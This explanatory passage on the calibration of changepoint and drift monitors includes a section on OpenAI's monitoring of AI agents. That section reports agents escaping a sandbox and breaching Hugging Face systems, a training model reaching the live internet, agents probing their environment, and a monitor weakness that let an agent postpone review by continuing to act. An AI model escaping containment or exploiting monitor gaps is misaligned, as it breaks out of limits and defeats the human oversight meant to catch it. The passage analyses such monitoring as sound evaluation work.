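The new monitor therefore raises its alarm at the same minute as the old one on every sequence of readings. Anything that depends only on alarm times and changepoints also stays the same, including the mean delay under all three measures, the mean time to a false alarm, the share of changes detected and the precision. Only the displayed number changes, from S_T to g(S_T).

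For example, a monitor might display a probability and raise an alarm when it reaches 0.80. If its engineers square every probability and move the threshold to 0.64, an alarm that used to show 0.90 now shows 0.81. If they instead take square roots and move the threshold to 0.894, the same alarm shows about 0.95. Alarms like this one are right equally often in all three versions, so at most one of the stated probabilities can be correct. All three versions also raise their alarms at the same times, so nobody could tell from the detection delays which version was running.

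The argument holds only if the threshold changes with the score. If the engineers squared the probabilities but kept the threshold at 0.80, the alarm would not sound until the original probability reached 0.894, and delays would usually grow. Anyone who corrects the confidence of a monitor in use should therefore check whether the alarm threshold was set for the original probabilities or the corrected ones.

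### The same alarms at 90% and at 68%

Suppose engineers test a monitor on 1,000 independent episodes, 100 of which contain a change:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No change | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The monitor catches 95% of the changes, with a mean delay of 6 minutes, and raises false alarms in 5% of the unchanged episodes. Of its 140 alarms, 95 are correct, a precision of 68%.

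Two versions of the software raise the same 140 alarms, so their delays are identical, but one displays "90%" with every alarm and the other displays "68%". Of the 140 alarms, 95 are correct. If the 90% figure were calibrated, about 126 would be correct, with a standard deviation of 3.5, so 95 is almost nine standard deviations too low. At 68%, the expected number is 95.2, almost exactly the observed count.

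The difference affects whether acting on an alarm is worth the money. Suppose acting on an alarm costs €8,000 and ignoring a real change costs €10,000, so acting is worthwhile when the probability of a real change is above 0.80. A manager who trusts the 90% version acts on all 140 alarms, which costs €1.12 million. A manager who trusts the 68% version ignores them and loses €950,000 on the 95 real changes. The overstated confidence costs €170,000, even though both managers were warned equally fast.

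The mean delay also leaves out the five missed changes. Suppose that 80 of the detected changes took 3 minutes to detect and the other 15 took 22 minutes, which gives the average of 6. If the monitor missed those 15 as well, its mean delay would fall to 3 minutes, even though it would catch only 80% of the changes. Anyone who publishes a mean delay therefore needs to publish the share of changes detected with it.

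Precision also depends on the base rate. If only 10 of the 1,000 episodes contained a change, the same monitor with the same delays would be right on about 16% of its alarms.

### Shiryaev's rule

One detector, Shiryaev's rule, does connect speed with confidence. It computes the posterior probability that the process has already changed, using the recursion from the bottling example at the start, and raises an alarm when that probability first reaches a threshold A. The rule assumes that a process that is still normal has a fixed probability ρ of changing at each step, and that the distributions of the readings before and after the change are known.

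The limit on false alarms given at the start follows from the definition of a posterior probability. Let p_T be the posterior probability at the time of the alarm. Given all the readings up to that time, the probability that the change has not yet happened is 1 − p_T, which is therefore also the probability that this particular alarm is false. Averaging over all the sequences of readings that could lead to an alarm gives

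P(false alarm) = E[1 − p_T] ≤ 1 − A.

The inequality holds because the rule raises an alarm only when p_T is at least A. Here, P(false alarm) is 1 minus the precision, not the false-alarm rate on unchanged shifts.

The actual share of false alarms is usually below this limit, because a single reading can raise the probability well above the threshold. With A = 0.90, if equal numbers of alarms came at 0.91, 0.95 and 0.98, the average would be 0.947 and about 5.3% of the alarms would be false. The precision equals the average stated probability at the alarm, and the threshold is only a lower limit on it.

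Shiryaev's rule is also fast. With independent readings and no limit on their number, it has the shortest mean delay of any rule with the same limit on the probability of a false alarm. The proof holds only if ρ and both distributions are right. In that case, one calculation provides both a quick alarm and a calibrated probability, but a quick alarm alone does not show that the probability is calibrated.

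### A wrong assumption about how often changes begin

An error in ρ can ruin the stated confidence while hardly affecting the alarm times. Write O for the posterior odds, p/(1 − p), and L for the likelihood ratio of the newest reading. In terms of odds, the recursion is

O_n = (O_{n−1} + ρ) × L_n / (1 − ρ).

When changes are rare, 1 − ρ is close to 1 and can be dropped. Substituting O_n = ρR_n then gives

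R_n = (R_{n−1} + 1) × L_n.

R is the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, which adds up the evidence for every possible starting time of the change. It is a special case of a recursion in Han and colleagues, with every starting time given a weight of 1. The monitor's stated odds are roughly the assumed rate of change, ρ, multiplied by R, and R depends only on the readings and their likelihood ratios.

Six readings show how close the approximation is. The last two columns use the exact recursion, starting from a process known to be normal:

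| Reading | Likelihood ratio | R | Posterior if ρ = 0.01 | Posterior if ρ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| 3 | 3 | 7.5 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 6 | 51 | 34% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 4 | 208 | 68% | 17% |
| 6 | 4.5 | 940.5 | 91% | 49% |

This is why the monitor in the earlier simulation example, which overestimated the rate tenfold, stated 90% when the correct probability was 47%. If the monitor assumes ρ = 0.01 when the true rate is 0.001, it states 90% at R = 900, where the correct odds are 0.9. The approximation holds when the evidence comes from a stretch much shorter than 1/ρ readings, which is 100 here. If the evidence comes mainly from a change that began ten readings ago, the exact probability is about 45% rather than 47%.

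A monitor with the correct rate and an alarm threshold of 47% would also raise its alarm when R reached about 900. The two monitors would therefore have almost the same alarm times, delays and times to a false alarm. At those alarms, the monitor with the correct rate would state a confidence of about 47%, while the other would state about 90%.

The 47% can also be derived from the mean time to a false alarm. On a normal process, the likelihood ratio averages 1, so R grows by an average of 1 per reading. An alarm at R = 900 therefore takes at least 900 readings on average if no change occurs. If changes begin once every 100 readings and false alarms come at a steady rate of one per 900, the chance that a change comes first is 900/(900 + 100), or 90%. If changes begin once every 1,000 readings, the chance is 900/(900 + 1,000), or 47%. Calculating precision from the time to a false alarm thus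 requires knowing how often changes begin, and this monitor uses the wrong rate.

Misstated confidence can make a monitor look faster. If both monitors use a threshold of 90%, the one with the correct rate raises an alarm only when R reaches about 9,000, ten times the value the other monitor needs. If the readings are normally distributed and the change shifts their average by one standard deviation, each reading after the change adds 0.5 on average to the natural logarithm of the evidence. A tenfold increase then takes about 4.6 more readings, so the monitor that exaggerates would raise its alarm almost five minutes earlier. A fair comparison of speed sets the thresholds so that both monitors have the same mean time to a false alarm.

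Errors in the likelihood ratio can have a similar effect. If a sensor sends each reading twice and the monitor treats the copies as independent, a ratio of 9 becomes 81. A real change then pushes the stated probability past 90% sooner, but so does a run of misleading readings.

### Calibrated but slow

A monitor could ignore the readings and still be calibrated. If changes begin at a true rate of 0.001 per minute, the probability that one has begun by minute n is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. A clock that displays this probability is calibrated at every minute. The probability reaches 90% at minute 2,302. If the clock sounds an alarm then, the process will have changed in 90% of trials, and in those trials the alarm will come an average of about 1,560 minutes (26 hours) after the change.

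With the same 90% threshold and the correct model, Shiryaev's rule detects a one-standard-deviation shift in under 20 minutes on average. But the clock would pass a binomial test of its 90% alarms just as easily.

A more realistic monitor might take one reading every ten minutes to save money. If it uses the right rate of change for ten-minute steps, its posterior probability is calibrated for the information it has, but it would take roughly two hours to detect the same shift. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on how much damage a faulty line does in two hours, which calibration tests don't measure.

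### OpenAI's account of its monitors

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes the company's monitoring of AI agents. That July, agents in internal testing of hacking ability had escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet, and then broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language press account, reports that OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active during that testing.

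OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitors running. According to Business Today, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox. This was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face in the original incident. In September, a model in training found a way to reach the live internet, and the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

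The monitors work in layers, according to Diario TI. Lightweight classifiers first look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activations. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, even if that means more false alarms. A language model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reads the full history and can run code to check the evidence. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds that the most advanced training runs and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, go straight to the language model reviewer.

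Later layers can turn a very imprecise first signal into a precise alert. In an invented example, 100 of a million transcripts contain a real incident. The classifiers pass on 95% of the real incidents and 5% of the harmless transcripts. Of what it receives, the reviewer passes on 90% of the real incidents and 2% of the harmless transcripts, and the investigating agent then passes on 90% and 1%.

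| Stage | Real incidents left | Harmless transcripts left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the classifiers | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| After the reviewer | 86 | 1,000 | 8% |
| After the investigating agent | 77 | 10 | 89% |

If the investigating agent escalated 5% of the harmless cases instead of 1%, there would be 50 false alerts instead of 10, and precision would fall to 61%. Each of the 77 correct alerts would still arrive at the same minute as before, so OpenAI's delays could come from a system with either level of precision.

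The September case shows that the monitors and the staff behind them can respond to a real escape within about 18 minutes. The replay shows that the new monitors would have raised an alert long before the breach if they had been running. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes OpenAI's belief that responders would have had "time to interrupt the activity".

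The two detections are weak evidence about other incidents. Even if the two cases were a random sample, detecting both would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 16%. OpenAI also expanded the system because of the Hugging Face incident, so the replay does not test how the monitors handle an unfamiliar incident. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay.

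The delays also depend on when timing starts. The replay measures them from the agents' escape, but Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity reaches the monitoring system. Activity can take a while to reach that system. NDTV Profit reports that the reviewer checks advanced training runs and Codex traffic at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

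METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, examined an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring, which was in use up to 21 July. According to Diario TI, they found that the monitor ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could postpone review indefinitely by continuing to act. Such a system could meet a 30-minute target measured from the monitor's first look with no limit on the delay between the event and its detection. METR and Redwood did not assess OpenAI's later changes, and OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses they found.

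The delay would be even longer if the event were defined as starting earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. If the event to detect is this probing rather than the escape, an alert 30 minutes after the escape could be weeks late.

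The largest gap concerns the alerts that turned out to be wrong. The press accounts support this summary:

| Quantity | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| Escape to alert, replay of the July incident | About 30 minutes |
| Escape to alert, September incident | Within 15 minutes |
| Alert to human review, September incident | 3 minutes |
| Share of test incidents detected | No figure |
| Share of alerts that were correct | No figure |
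| Stated confidence of the alerts | No figure |

Diario TI states that OpenAI's post compares monitors built on different models but gives no numerical detection rates. A reader who wants the share of correct alerts should look in the post's section on audits of current internal traffic.

According to Diario TI, false alarms are common enough that OpenAI cannot send round-the-clock notifications for every workload. Only alerts from the most advanced training runs can wake a member of staff at night. Notifications for other traffic go out only during working hours, and those for internal Codex traffic are switched off. An alert that the monitor raises within 15 minutes, at 18:00 on a Friday, could therefore wait another 63 hours if staff return at 9:00 on Monday. Low precision can thus delay the human response even when the monitor is fast.

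Precision also matters because the responses are disruptive. The Tribune reports that OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days after the September escape. OpenAI is also working on a safeguard that would pause activity automatically if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. Whether automatic pauses are worth the disruption depends on how many critical alerts are false.

OpenAI also tracks trends in misalignment flags during training and uses them to help decide whether to continue or modify the training, according to *How we measure alignment*. If the number of flags doubles in a week, the model may be misbehaving more often, or the monitor may be raising more false alarms about new but harmless behaviour. How quickly the monitor raises flags doesn't show which explanation is right, but checking a random sample of each week's flags can.

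Some of the data for measuring missed incidents already exists. Diario TI reports that OpenAI takes a random 5% of the traffic that its first classifiers do not flag and sends it to the next layer of review. Each incident found in that sample represents about 20 in the unflagged traffic, as in the earlier audit of bottling shifts. But the next layer is a language model, and the sample reveals only the misses that this model recognises. To find the rest, people would have to check some of the transcripts it clears.

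To measure precision, OpenAI would need to record the outcome of every alert over a fixed period. If staff investigated 400 top-priority alerts in a month and found that 120 were real incidents, the precision would be 30%, whether the alerts arrived in 15 minutes or 15 hours. If the monitors also attached a probability to each alert, OpenAI could use the same 400 outcomes to check whether those probabilities matched how often the alerts were right.

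## Confidence stated at the moment of an alarm

A monitor raises an alarm when its score has just become high, either because the process has changed or because a run of readings happens to look like a change. Recording the outcome of every alarm therefore tests an unusual set of reports, some of them selected because chance pushed the score up. Confidence stated at alarms needs its own test, even if the monitor is calibrated over all its reports.

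Suppose the bottling monitor states a probability every half hour for 1,000 shifts. In 20 shifts the process changes, and the monitor then states 90% at nine checks in a row. In another 20 shifts, a run of light bottles pushes the probability to 90% at one check before it falls back.

| | Process changed | Process unchanged | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports at 90% | 180 | 20 | 90% |
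| First report at 90% in a shift | 20 | 20 | 50% |

A technician who responds to the first report at 90% finds nothing wrong on half the visits, even though the 90% point would lie exactly on the diagonal of a reliability diagram of all the half-hourly reports. This is because each real change persists long enough to add nine correct reports to the record, while each false alarm adds one wrong report.

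### Repeated looks at the same test

A test's 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single look at the data. If someone runs 30 independent daily tests on a process that never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Suppose the software displays "95% confidence" with each alarm, and 10 months in 100 contain a real change. About 71 of the 90 unchanged months will have a false alarm. Even if the test catches all ten changes and never raises an alarm too early in those months, only 12% of the months' first alarms (10 of 81) are right.

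The chance grows more slowly if each test uses all the data so far, because successive tests share data. For normally distributed readings, it is about 19% after ten equally spaced tests and 25% after twenty. It still approaches 100% as the number of tests grows without limit.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated this kind of monitoring with five drift detectors, which compare new data with a reference set. The population stability index (PSI) compares the shares of records in each of ten bins. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares distributions one column at a time, while MMD and LSDD measure distances between whole distributions. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell new records from reference records and raises an alarm if the classifier succeeds too often.

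The dataset had about 30,000 census records with 14 columns. In the runs without drift, each detector checked a random batch from the same data every day for 30 days, and Singh repeated each run with five random seeds. In the runs with drift, Singh gradually raised the ages in the new batches by 5 to 20 years over ten days.

| Detector | False-alarm days in 30, batches of 50 | Batches of 100 | Batches of 200 | Batches of 300 | Drift days detected, 20-year shift |
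|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 84% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 46% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0% |

PSI raised an alarm every day with batches of 50, because a bin that should hold five records often holds three or seven by chance, and its usual threshold of 0.2 is the same for every batch size. With batches of 200, it raised false alarms on about 5% of days. If days are independent, roughly four in five months would have at least one false alarm. MMD had few false alarms but never detected the drift. KS did best overall, though its average detection delay rose from 2.0 days for the 20-year shift to 7.4 days for a 5-year shift.

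The results for KS, LSDD and MMD do not match their stated 5% level. Over all ten batch sizes, KS raised 11 false alarms in 1,500 simulated days, where a 5% test should raise about 75. Singh writes that a Bonferroni correction for the 14 columns substantially reduced false alarms, but the tables show identical counts with and without it. Singh gives the corrected level as 0.007, although 0.05/14 is 0.0036. The simulation therefore supports the need to measure a detector's real false-alarm rate more strongly than it supports the claim that 5% tests produce frequent alarms in practice.

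### Why correct odds survive early stopping

Some statisticians argue that Bayesian monitors do not have this problem. In 2014 the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder defended optional stopping, which means looking at the results so far to decide whether to collect more data. De Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, describe and repeat his simulation. It compares two hypotheses about a series of readings with a standard deviation of 1. Under the first, the true mean is 0. Under the second, the true mean is itself a random draw from a standard normal distribution. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the odds for the second after n readings with average x̄ are

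odds = exp(n²x̄² / (2(n + 1))) / √(n + 1).

Ten readings that average 0.88 give odds of about 10 to 1. Rouder ran 20,000 experiments under each hypothesis and stopped each one when the odds reached 10 to 1 in either direction, or after 25 readings. He then grouped the experiments by their final odds and counted how many in each group came from each hypothesis. The observed odds matched the stated odds, just as they did with a fixed number of readings.

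The formula shows that this setup imitated an alarm well. Even if 25 readings average exactly zero, the odds for a zero mean are only √26 to 1, or about 5.1 to 1, which is too low to stop an experiment early. Every experiment that stopped early therefore stopped because the evidence for an effect had just become strong.

Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2020), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, give a short proof. Let y be any complete record of readings on which the monitor stops with odds c. By the definition of the odds, y is c times as probable under the second hypothesis, H₁, as under the first, H₀:

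P(y | H₁) = c × P(y | H₀).

Adding this up over all the records that end with odds c gives

P(stop with odds c | H₁) = c × P(stop with odds c | H₀).

The stopping rule determines which records go into the sum, but each of them is c times as probable under H₁ as under H₀, so their total probability is too. If c is 9 and three such records have probabilities of 0.010, 0.004 and 0.001 under H₀, their total is 0.015 under H₀ and 0.135 under H₁. If each hypothesis supplies the same number of trials, 90% of the trials that end in one of these records come from H₁.

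The half-hourly bottling monitor failed because its stated probability ignored some of the readings. A probability that had stayed at 90% for nine checks was much better evidence than one that had just reached 90%, but the monitor gave the same figure for both. A correct posterior probability, such as the one in Shiryaev's rule, uses all the readings so far and would have been different in the two cases.

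The same sum also limits false alarms. If a monitor stops only at odds of 20 to 1 or more for H₁, each record on which it stops is at most one twentieth as probable under H₀ as under H₁, so the chance of ever stopping when H₀ is true is at most 5%, however often anyone looks. De Heide and Grünwald point out that this limit holds for every Bayesian test in which H₀ is a single known distribution, but only in special cases otherwise. The limit also covers only a single question about the whole series, so a detector that considers a new possible starting time at every reading can still be certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

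### De Heide and Grünwald's reply

In the proof, P(y | H₁) is an average over all effect sizes the prior allows. Rouder's trials matched that average because he drew each true mean from the prior. De Heide and Grünwald accept this result but ask what happens when the real effects don't come from the prior.

De Heide and Grünwald's main example tests whether a new fertiliser changes the average height of wheat from 1 metre. The standard prior in software for the effect size is a Cauchy distribution, which gives very large effects a lot of probability. When they drew the effects from this prior, the stated odds were calibrated, even when experiments stopped at odds of 10 to 1. They then fixed the new average at 1.3 metres, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. With ten readings in every experiment, the stated odds were slightly off. With early stopping, the stated odds were on average significantly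 higher than the observed odds. Other fixed effects gave similar results.

Rouder's simpler model allows an exact calculation of this error. Suppose half the trials have a mean of 0 and the other half a mean of exactly 0.3, and consider the trials that stop with odds of 10 to 1, a stated probability of 91%:

| Readings at the alarm | Average needed, above or below 0 | Stated probability of an effect | Actual share with an effect |
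|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.07 | 91% | 63% |
| 5 | 1.24 | 91% | 72% |
| 10 | 0.88 | 91% | 82% |
| 25 | 0.57 | 91% | 92% |

Stated confidence is most exaggerated in the earliest alarms. An average of 2.07 after two readings would be good evidence of an effect if large effects were common, as they are under the prior. If every real effect is 0.3, such an average is mostly luck, whether or not there is an effect. If every real effect were 2.0, the same two-reading alarm would be right 97% of the time, and the stated confidence of 91% would be too low. These errors cancel out only when effects of different sizes occur in the proportions set by the prior.

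Whether this matters depends on whether anyone believes the prior. The Cauchy prior gives a more than one in twenty chance that a new fertiliser adds at least 6 metres on average to a crop that normally reaches 2 metres. De Heide and Grünwald also asked several Bayesians who use a standard prior for a coin's bias whether they would accept a bet that is favourable under that prior. They would win 11 cents if the chance of heads was within 0.01 of 0 or 1, and lose 100 cents if it was between 0.49 and 0.51. Most declined. They used the prior for convenience, so coins simulated from it would not resemble the coins they expected to meet.

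Some assumptions are harmless. De Heide and Grünwald found that, with the usual prior for an unknown noise level, the odds were calibrated at every noise level they simulated. Hendriksen and colleagues prove this for stopping rules that do not depend on the scale of measurement, such as stopping when the evidence reaches 20 to 1. Their proof does not cover a rule that stops when the sum of the squared readings reaches 20, because that sum depends on the scale. Priors that depend on the design of the experiment are at the other extreme. If a researcher plans 40 pots of wheat but checks the results after 23, the standard prior for regression is different for 23 pots than for 40, and it is unclear which prior the trials should be drawn from.

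Stopping early can be a good policy even when the stated odds are wrong. De Heide and Grünwald cite a simulation study in which a Bayesian test with optional stopping needed considerably fewer readings on average than a standard test with the same error rates. The study took those error rates from a table of simulated results rather than reading the odds as probabilities.

### Which trials to simulate

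For a tester, the dispute is about which trials to use. If the simulated changes are drawn from the monitor's own prior, as in the earlier simulations of the bottling line, the trials test only the monitor's arithmetic.

To test the displayed confidence, engineers should simulate faults in the proportions the factory is likely to produce. If maintenance records show that most faults move the average fill by 1 to 3 grams, most simulated faults should too. The share of trials with a fault also has to match the factory's likely rate. Engineers can then repeat the simulation with every fault fixed at 1 gram, then 2, then 5, to see at which sizes the monitor overstates its confidence.

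Requiring calibration at every fixed effect size would be too strict. The monitor in the table above has no information that every effect is 0.3, and no monitor can be calibrated for each possible effect when the effects can't be distinguished from the readings. De Heide and Grünwald ask only that the stated odds remain reasonable under such checks. One sensible standard is calibration for the expected mix of faults, plus a published figure for the effect size at which the alarms are least reliable.

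### Ranges for when the change began

The selection problem is harder for a time range, such as "between 14:05 and 14:25". Such a range always misses the changepoint after a false alarm, which puts a ceiling on its coverage:

P(range contains changepoint T) ≤ P(no alarm before T).

Before T, the readings behave exactly as they would if no change were coming. If the detector is certain to raise an alarm eventually on an unchanged process, the ceiling on the right-hand side falls towards zero as T gets later. If false alarms come at a steady rate of one per 1,000 readings, the ceiling is about 90% for a change at reading 105, 37% at reading 1,000 and 5% at reading 3,000. No method of calculating the range can exceed this ceiling unless the range includes every future time, which would make it useless.

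This is why Saha and Ramdas guarantee coverage only after a correct alarm. In their 2025 simulations of CUSUM with a small shift in the mean, coverage after a correct alarm was 91.6% when the change came at reading 100 and 90.2% when it came at reading 500. Coverage over all runs fell from 86.4% to 54.6%.

Their method considers each reading t up to the alarm as a possible changepoint and looks for evidence against it. If the change really came later than t, some readings just after t will look normal. If it came earlier, some readings just before t will look abnormal. The method measures both with likelihood ratios, multiplied over stretches of readings that start at t and run forwards or backwards, and takes the largest product. For a 90% range, it keeps t if this product is below

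2 / (0.10 × r_t),

where r_t is the probability that the detector would reach reading t without an alarm on an unchanged process. The 2 is there because the evidence can come from either side. The factor r_t is needed because only trials that reach the change without an alarm count. If half the trials do, the method can miss the changepoint in at most 5% of all trials to keep misses to 10% of those that count. The limit is then 40 instead of 20, so the range gets wider.

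To estimate r_t, engineers run the detector on many simulated unchanged streams and count how many reach t. They can do this without knowing how the detector works inside, as long as they can run it on artificial data. A second version of the method also simulates streams with a change at t and sets the limit from the evidence those streams produce. It gives narrower ranges but needs a statistical model of the readings after the change.

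### Ranges that need no model of the readings

In 2026 Saha and Ramdas replaced the likelihood ratios with ranks. Their newer method assumes only that every order of the readings before the change is equally likely, and likewise for those after it. Starting at a candidate change time t, the method compares each new reading with all those since t and records the share that the new reading exceeds, with ties broken at random. If the change happened at t, these shares p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it happened later, the readings after the real change tend to rank unusually high or low.

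The method accumulates evidence against t by multiplying factors of the form 1 + λ(p − 0.5). The program keeps λ between −1 and 1 and adjusts it using earlier ranks. It rejects t if the product ever exceeds 1/(α × r_t). A similar calculation running backwards from t rejects candidates that are too late. With α = 0.05 in each direction, the resulting range has at least 90% coverage after a correct alarm.

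No factor can exceed 1.5, so even with perfect separation and r_t = 1, the product cannot pass 20 in fewer than eight readings. A detector that raises an alarm three readings after a change leaves too little data to rule out early candidates, so fast detection can make the range less precise.

The method must also estimate r_t without a model of the readings. If the detector uses only ranks of this kind, its false-alarm times follow the same distribution for any data, so simulations with random numbers between 0 and 1 are enough to estimate r_t. For other detectors, Saha and Ramdas suggest running the detector on reshuffled copies of historical data from before any change.

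All the ranges in this table had a target of 90%:

| Method | Simulated change | Runs per setting | Coverage after a correct alarm | Average number of readings in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, known distributions, general limit | 0 to 1, at reading 500 | 500 | 94.2% | 12.2 |
| 2025, known distributions, simulated limit | 0 to 1, at reading 500 | 500 | 90.8% | 9.3 |
| 2025, means known only to lie in given ranges | 0 to 1, at reading 100 or 500 | 500 | 94–98% | 15–24 |
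| 2026, no model, higher alarm thresholds | −1 to 1, at readings 500 to 4,500 | 100 | 91–94% | 8.6–9.0 |
| 2026, no model, lower alarm thresholds | −1 to 1, at readings 500 to 4,500 | 100 | 93–100% | 21–131 |

The range sizes in the two papers are not comparable, because the 2026 simulations used a change twice as large and their averages exclude alarms that came soon after the change, when ranges tend to be wide. With 100 runs, the coverage figures have a standard error of up to about 3 percentage points.

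In most settings, coverage was above 90%, because the methods guarantee at least the stated level. A "90%" range that contains the changepoint 98% of the time meets the guarantee, but it is not calibrated and is wider than necessary. Coverage below the stated level is a more serious error. Saha and Ramdas also tested a 2007 method that relies on large-sample approximations, and its 90% ranges contained the changepoint only 77% to 84% of the time after a correct alarm.

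In one of the 2026 examples, a program checked a series of wines that switched from white to red at number 400. After the alarm, the method gave 387 as the earliest plausible changepoint at 90% confidence, so a winery could release the first 386 bottles and hold the rest. This was correct, but a single trial can't show how often the method would be right.

### A simulation test for alarms and ranges

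Engineers can test both kinds of statement with one simulation program, but each kind needs its own set of trials. The probability that an alarm is real depends on how often changes begin, so the trials that test it need realistic changepoints. Coverage after a correct alarm should hold for every changepoint, so it needs separate tests at early, typical and late changepoints.

1. Fix the alarm rule, and decide that each run ends at its first alarm. Record only the probability and range displayed at that moment.
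2. For the test of the probability, draw the time and size of each change from the factory's records. For the test of the range, fix the changepoint and size in advance, and use several combinations.
3. Run the complete monitor on each artificial stream, including any period in which it learns what normal readings look like. Let it continue until it raises an alarm, because cutting runs short would leave out the slowest detections.
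4. Mark an alarm as correct if it comes at or after the changepoint. Group the alarms by stated probability, and compare each group's average with the share that were correct, using the binomial test.
5. For the range, set aside the runs with a false alarm before the change. Count how often the range contains the changepoint in the remaining runs, and report how many runs were set aside.
6. Repeat both tests with artificial readings that break the monitor's assumptions, for example with smaller changes or with readings that depend on earlier ones.

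Estimating a rate near 90% to within 2 points takes 865 correct alarms. If only 60% of runs reach the changepoint without a false alarm, collecting that many takes about 1,440 runs for each combination of changepoint and size.

Suppose the engineers run the monitor on 2,000 streams with realistic changepoints. The monitor states an average probability of 92% at its alarms, and 1,400 of the 2,000 alarms (70%) are correct. If the stated probability were calibrated, about 1,840 alarms would have been correct, so it is far too high. Among the 1,400 correct alarms, the 90% range contains the changepoint 1,267 times, or 90.5%, with a 95% interval from about 89% to 92%. The range passes this first check, but the engineers still have to test it at fixed changepoints.

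A technician who sees "92% confident that the process has changed, between 14:05 and 14:25 with 90% confidence" might multiply the two and conclude that there is about an 83% chance the change began in those 20 minutes. In the simulation, the change began within the stated range for 1,267 of 2,000 alarms, or 63%. Correcting the 92% to 70% would fix this without changing the range.

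## What tests of AI monitors have found

The bottling monitor can calculate its probability from a statistical model of fill weights. No comparable model exists for deciding whether a chatbot's answer is false or a conversation is dangerous, so an AI monitor has to get its confidence another way. It can state its confidence as a number, report the probability it assigns to its answer, compare its answers over repeated runs, or pass its internal activations to a small classifier. Researchers have tested all four methods, mostly on language models that judge text.

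### Where the number comes from

A developer can ask a language model for a verdict and a confidence percentage. The model generates "90%" in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process makes the number match how often such verdicts are right.

Answer probabilities come from an earlier step. Before producing each token, which is a word or part of a word, a language model gives every possible token a score z and converts the scores into probabilities:

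p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j)

If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", with scores of 4.0 and 1.8, the probability of "yes" is 0.90. Decision models return one such probability for each label the user supplies. The method works less well for a judge that reasons at length, because its reasoning may have made one verdict almost certain before it answers.

Language models choose tokens partly at random, so a developer can also run the same monitor ten times and use the share of runs that agree as its confidence. If nine of ten runs find an error, the confidence is 90%. This takes about ten times as much compute as a single run, and it measures consistency, not accuracy, so a monitor that makes the same mistake on every run gets 100%.

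A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A probe learns from labeled examples, and its output estimates whatever the labels recorded, such as whether a conversation is dangerous or whether a judge's verdict is correct.

All of these methods except decision models are also commonly used to measure a model's confidence in its own answers, which is different from its confidence when reviewing another model's answers. Suppose a chatbot writes that a bridge opened in 1932 and adds "90% sure", and a second model reviews the claim and reports with 90% confidence that it is false. The chatbot is right if the bridge opened in 1932, and the reviewer is right if it didn't. A model can be well calibrated when it answers questions but badly calibrated when it reviews, because the statements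 it reviews come from other models and contain a different share of errors. If both models have learned the same wrong date, the reviewer may approve it with high confidence.

### Numbers that models write

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compared three of these methods on the same task. Eight language models acted as judges, each reading two responses to a question, reasoning about them and choosing the better one. Most of the data came from a collection called PPE. In 12,700 of its pairs, the response that correctly solved a problem in a subject such as mathematics or coding counted as better. In another 10,200, the response a person had preferred counted as better. Two other collections tested the judges on unfamiliar material: JudgeBench, with 620 pairs of a correct and an incorrect response, and RewardBench, with about 3,000 pairs, many of them from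 ordinary chat.

The table gives the range of expected calibration error (ECE) over the eight judges:

| Test | Written number | Agreement over ten runs | Probe | Judges for which the probe had the lowest ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, correct answers | 0.07–0.21 | 0.10–0.29 | 0.02–0.12 | 7 of 8 |
| PPE, human preferences | 0.09–0.22 | 0.07–0.32 | 0.04–0.17 | 6 of 8 |
| JudgeBench | 0.11–0.26 | 0.10–0.28 | 0.05–0.14 | 7 of 8 |
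| RewardBench | 0.01–0.08 | 0.03–0.25 | 0.07–0.19 | 0 of 8 |

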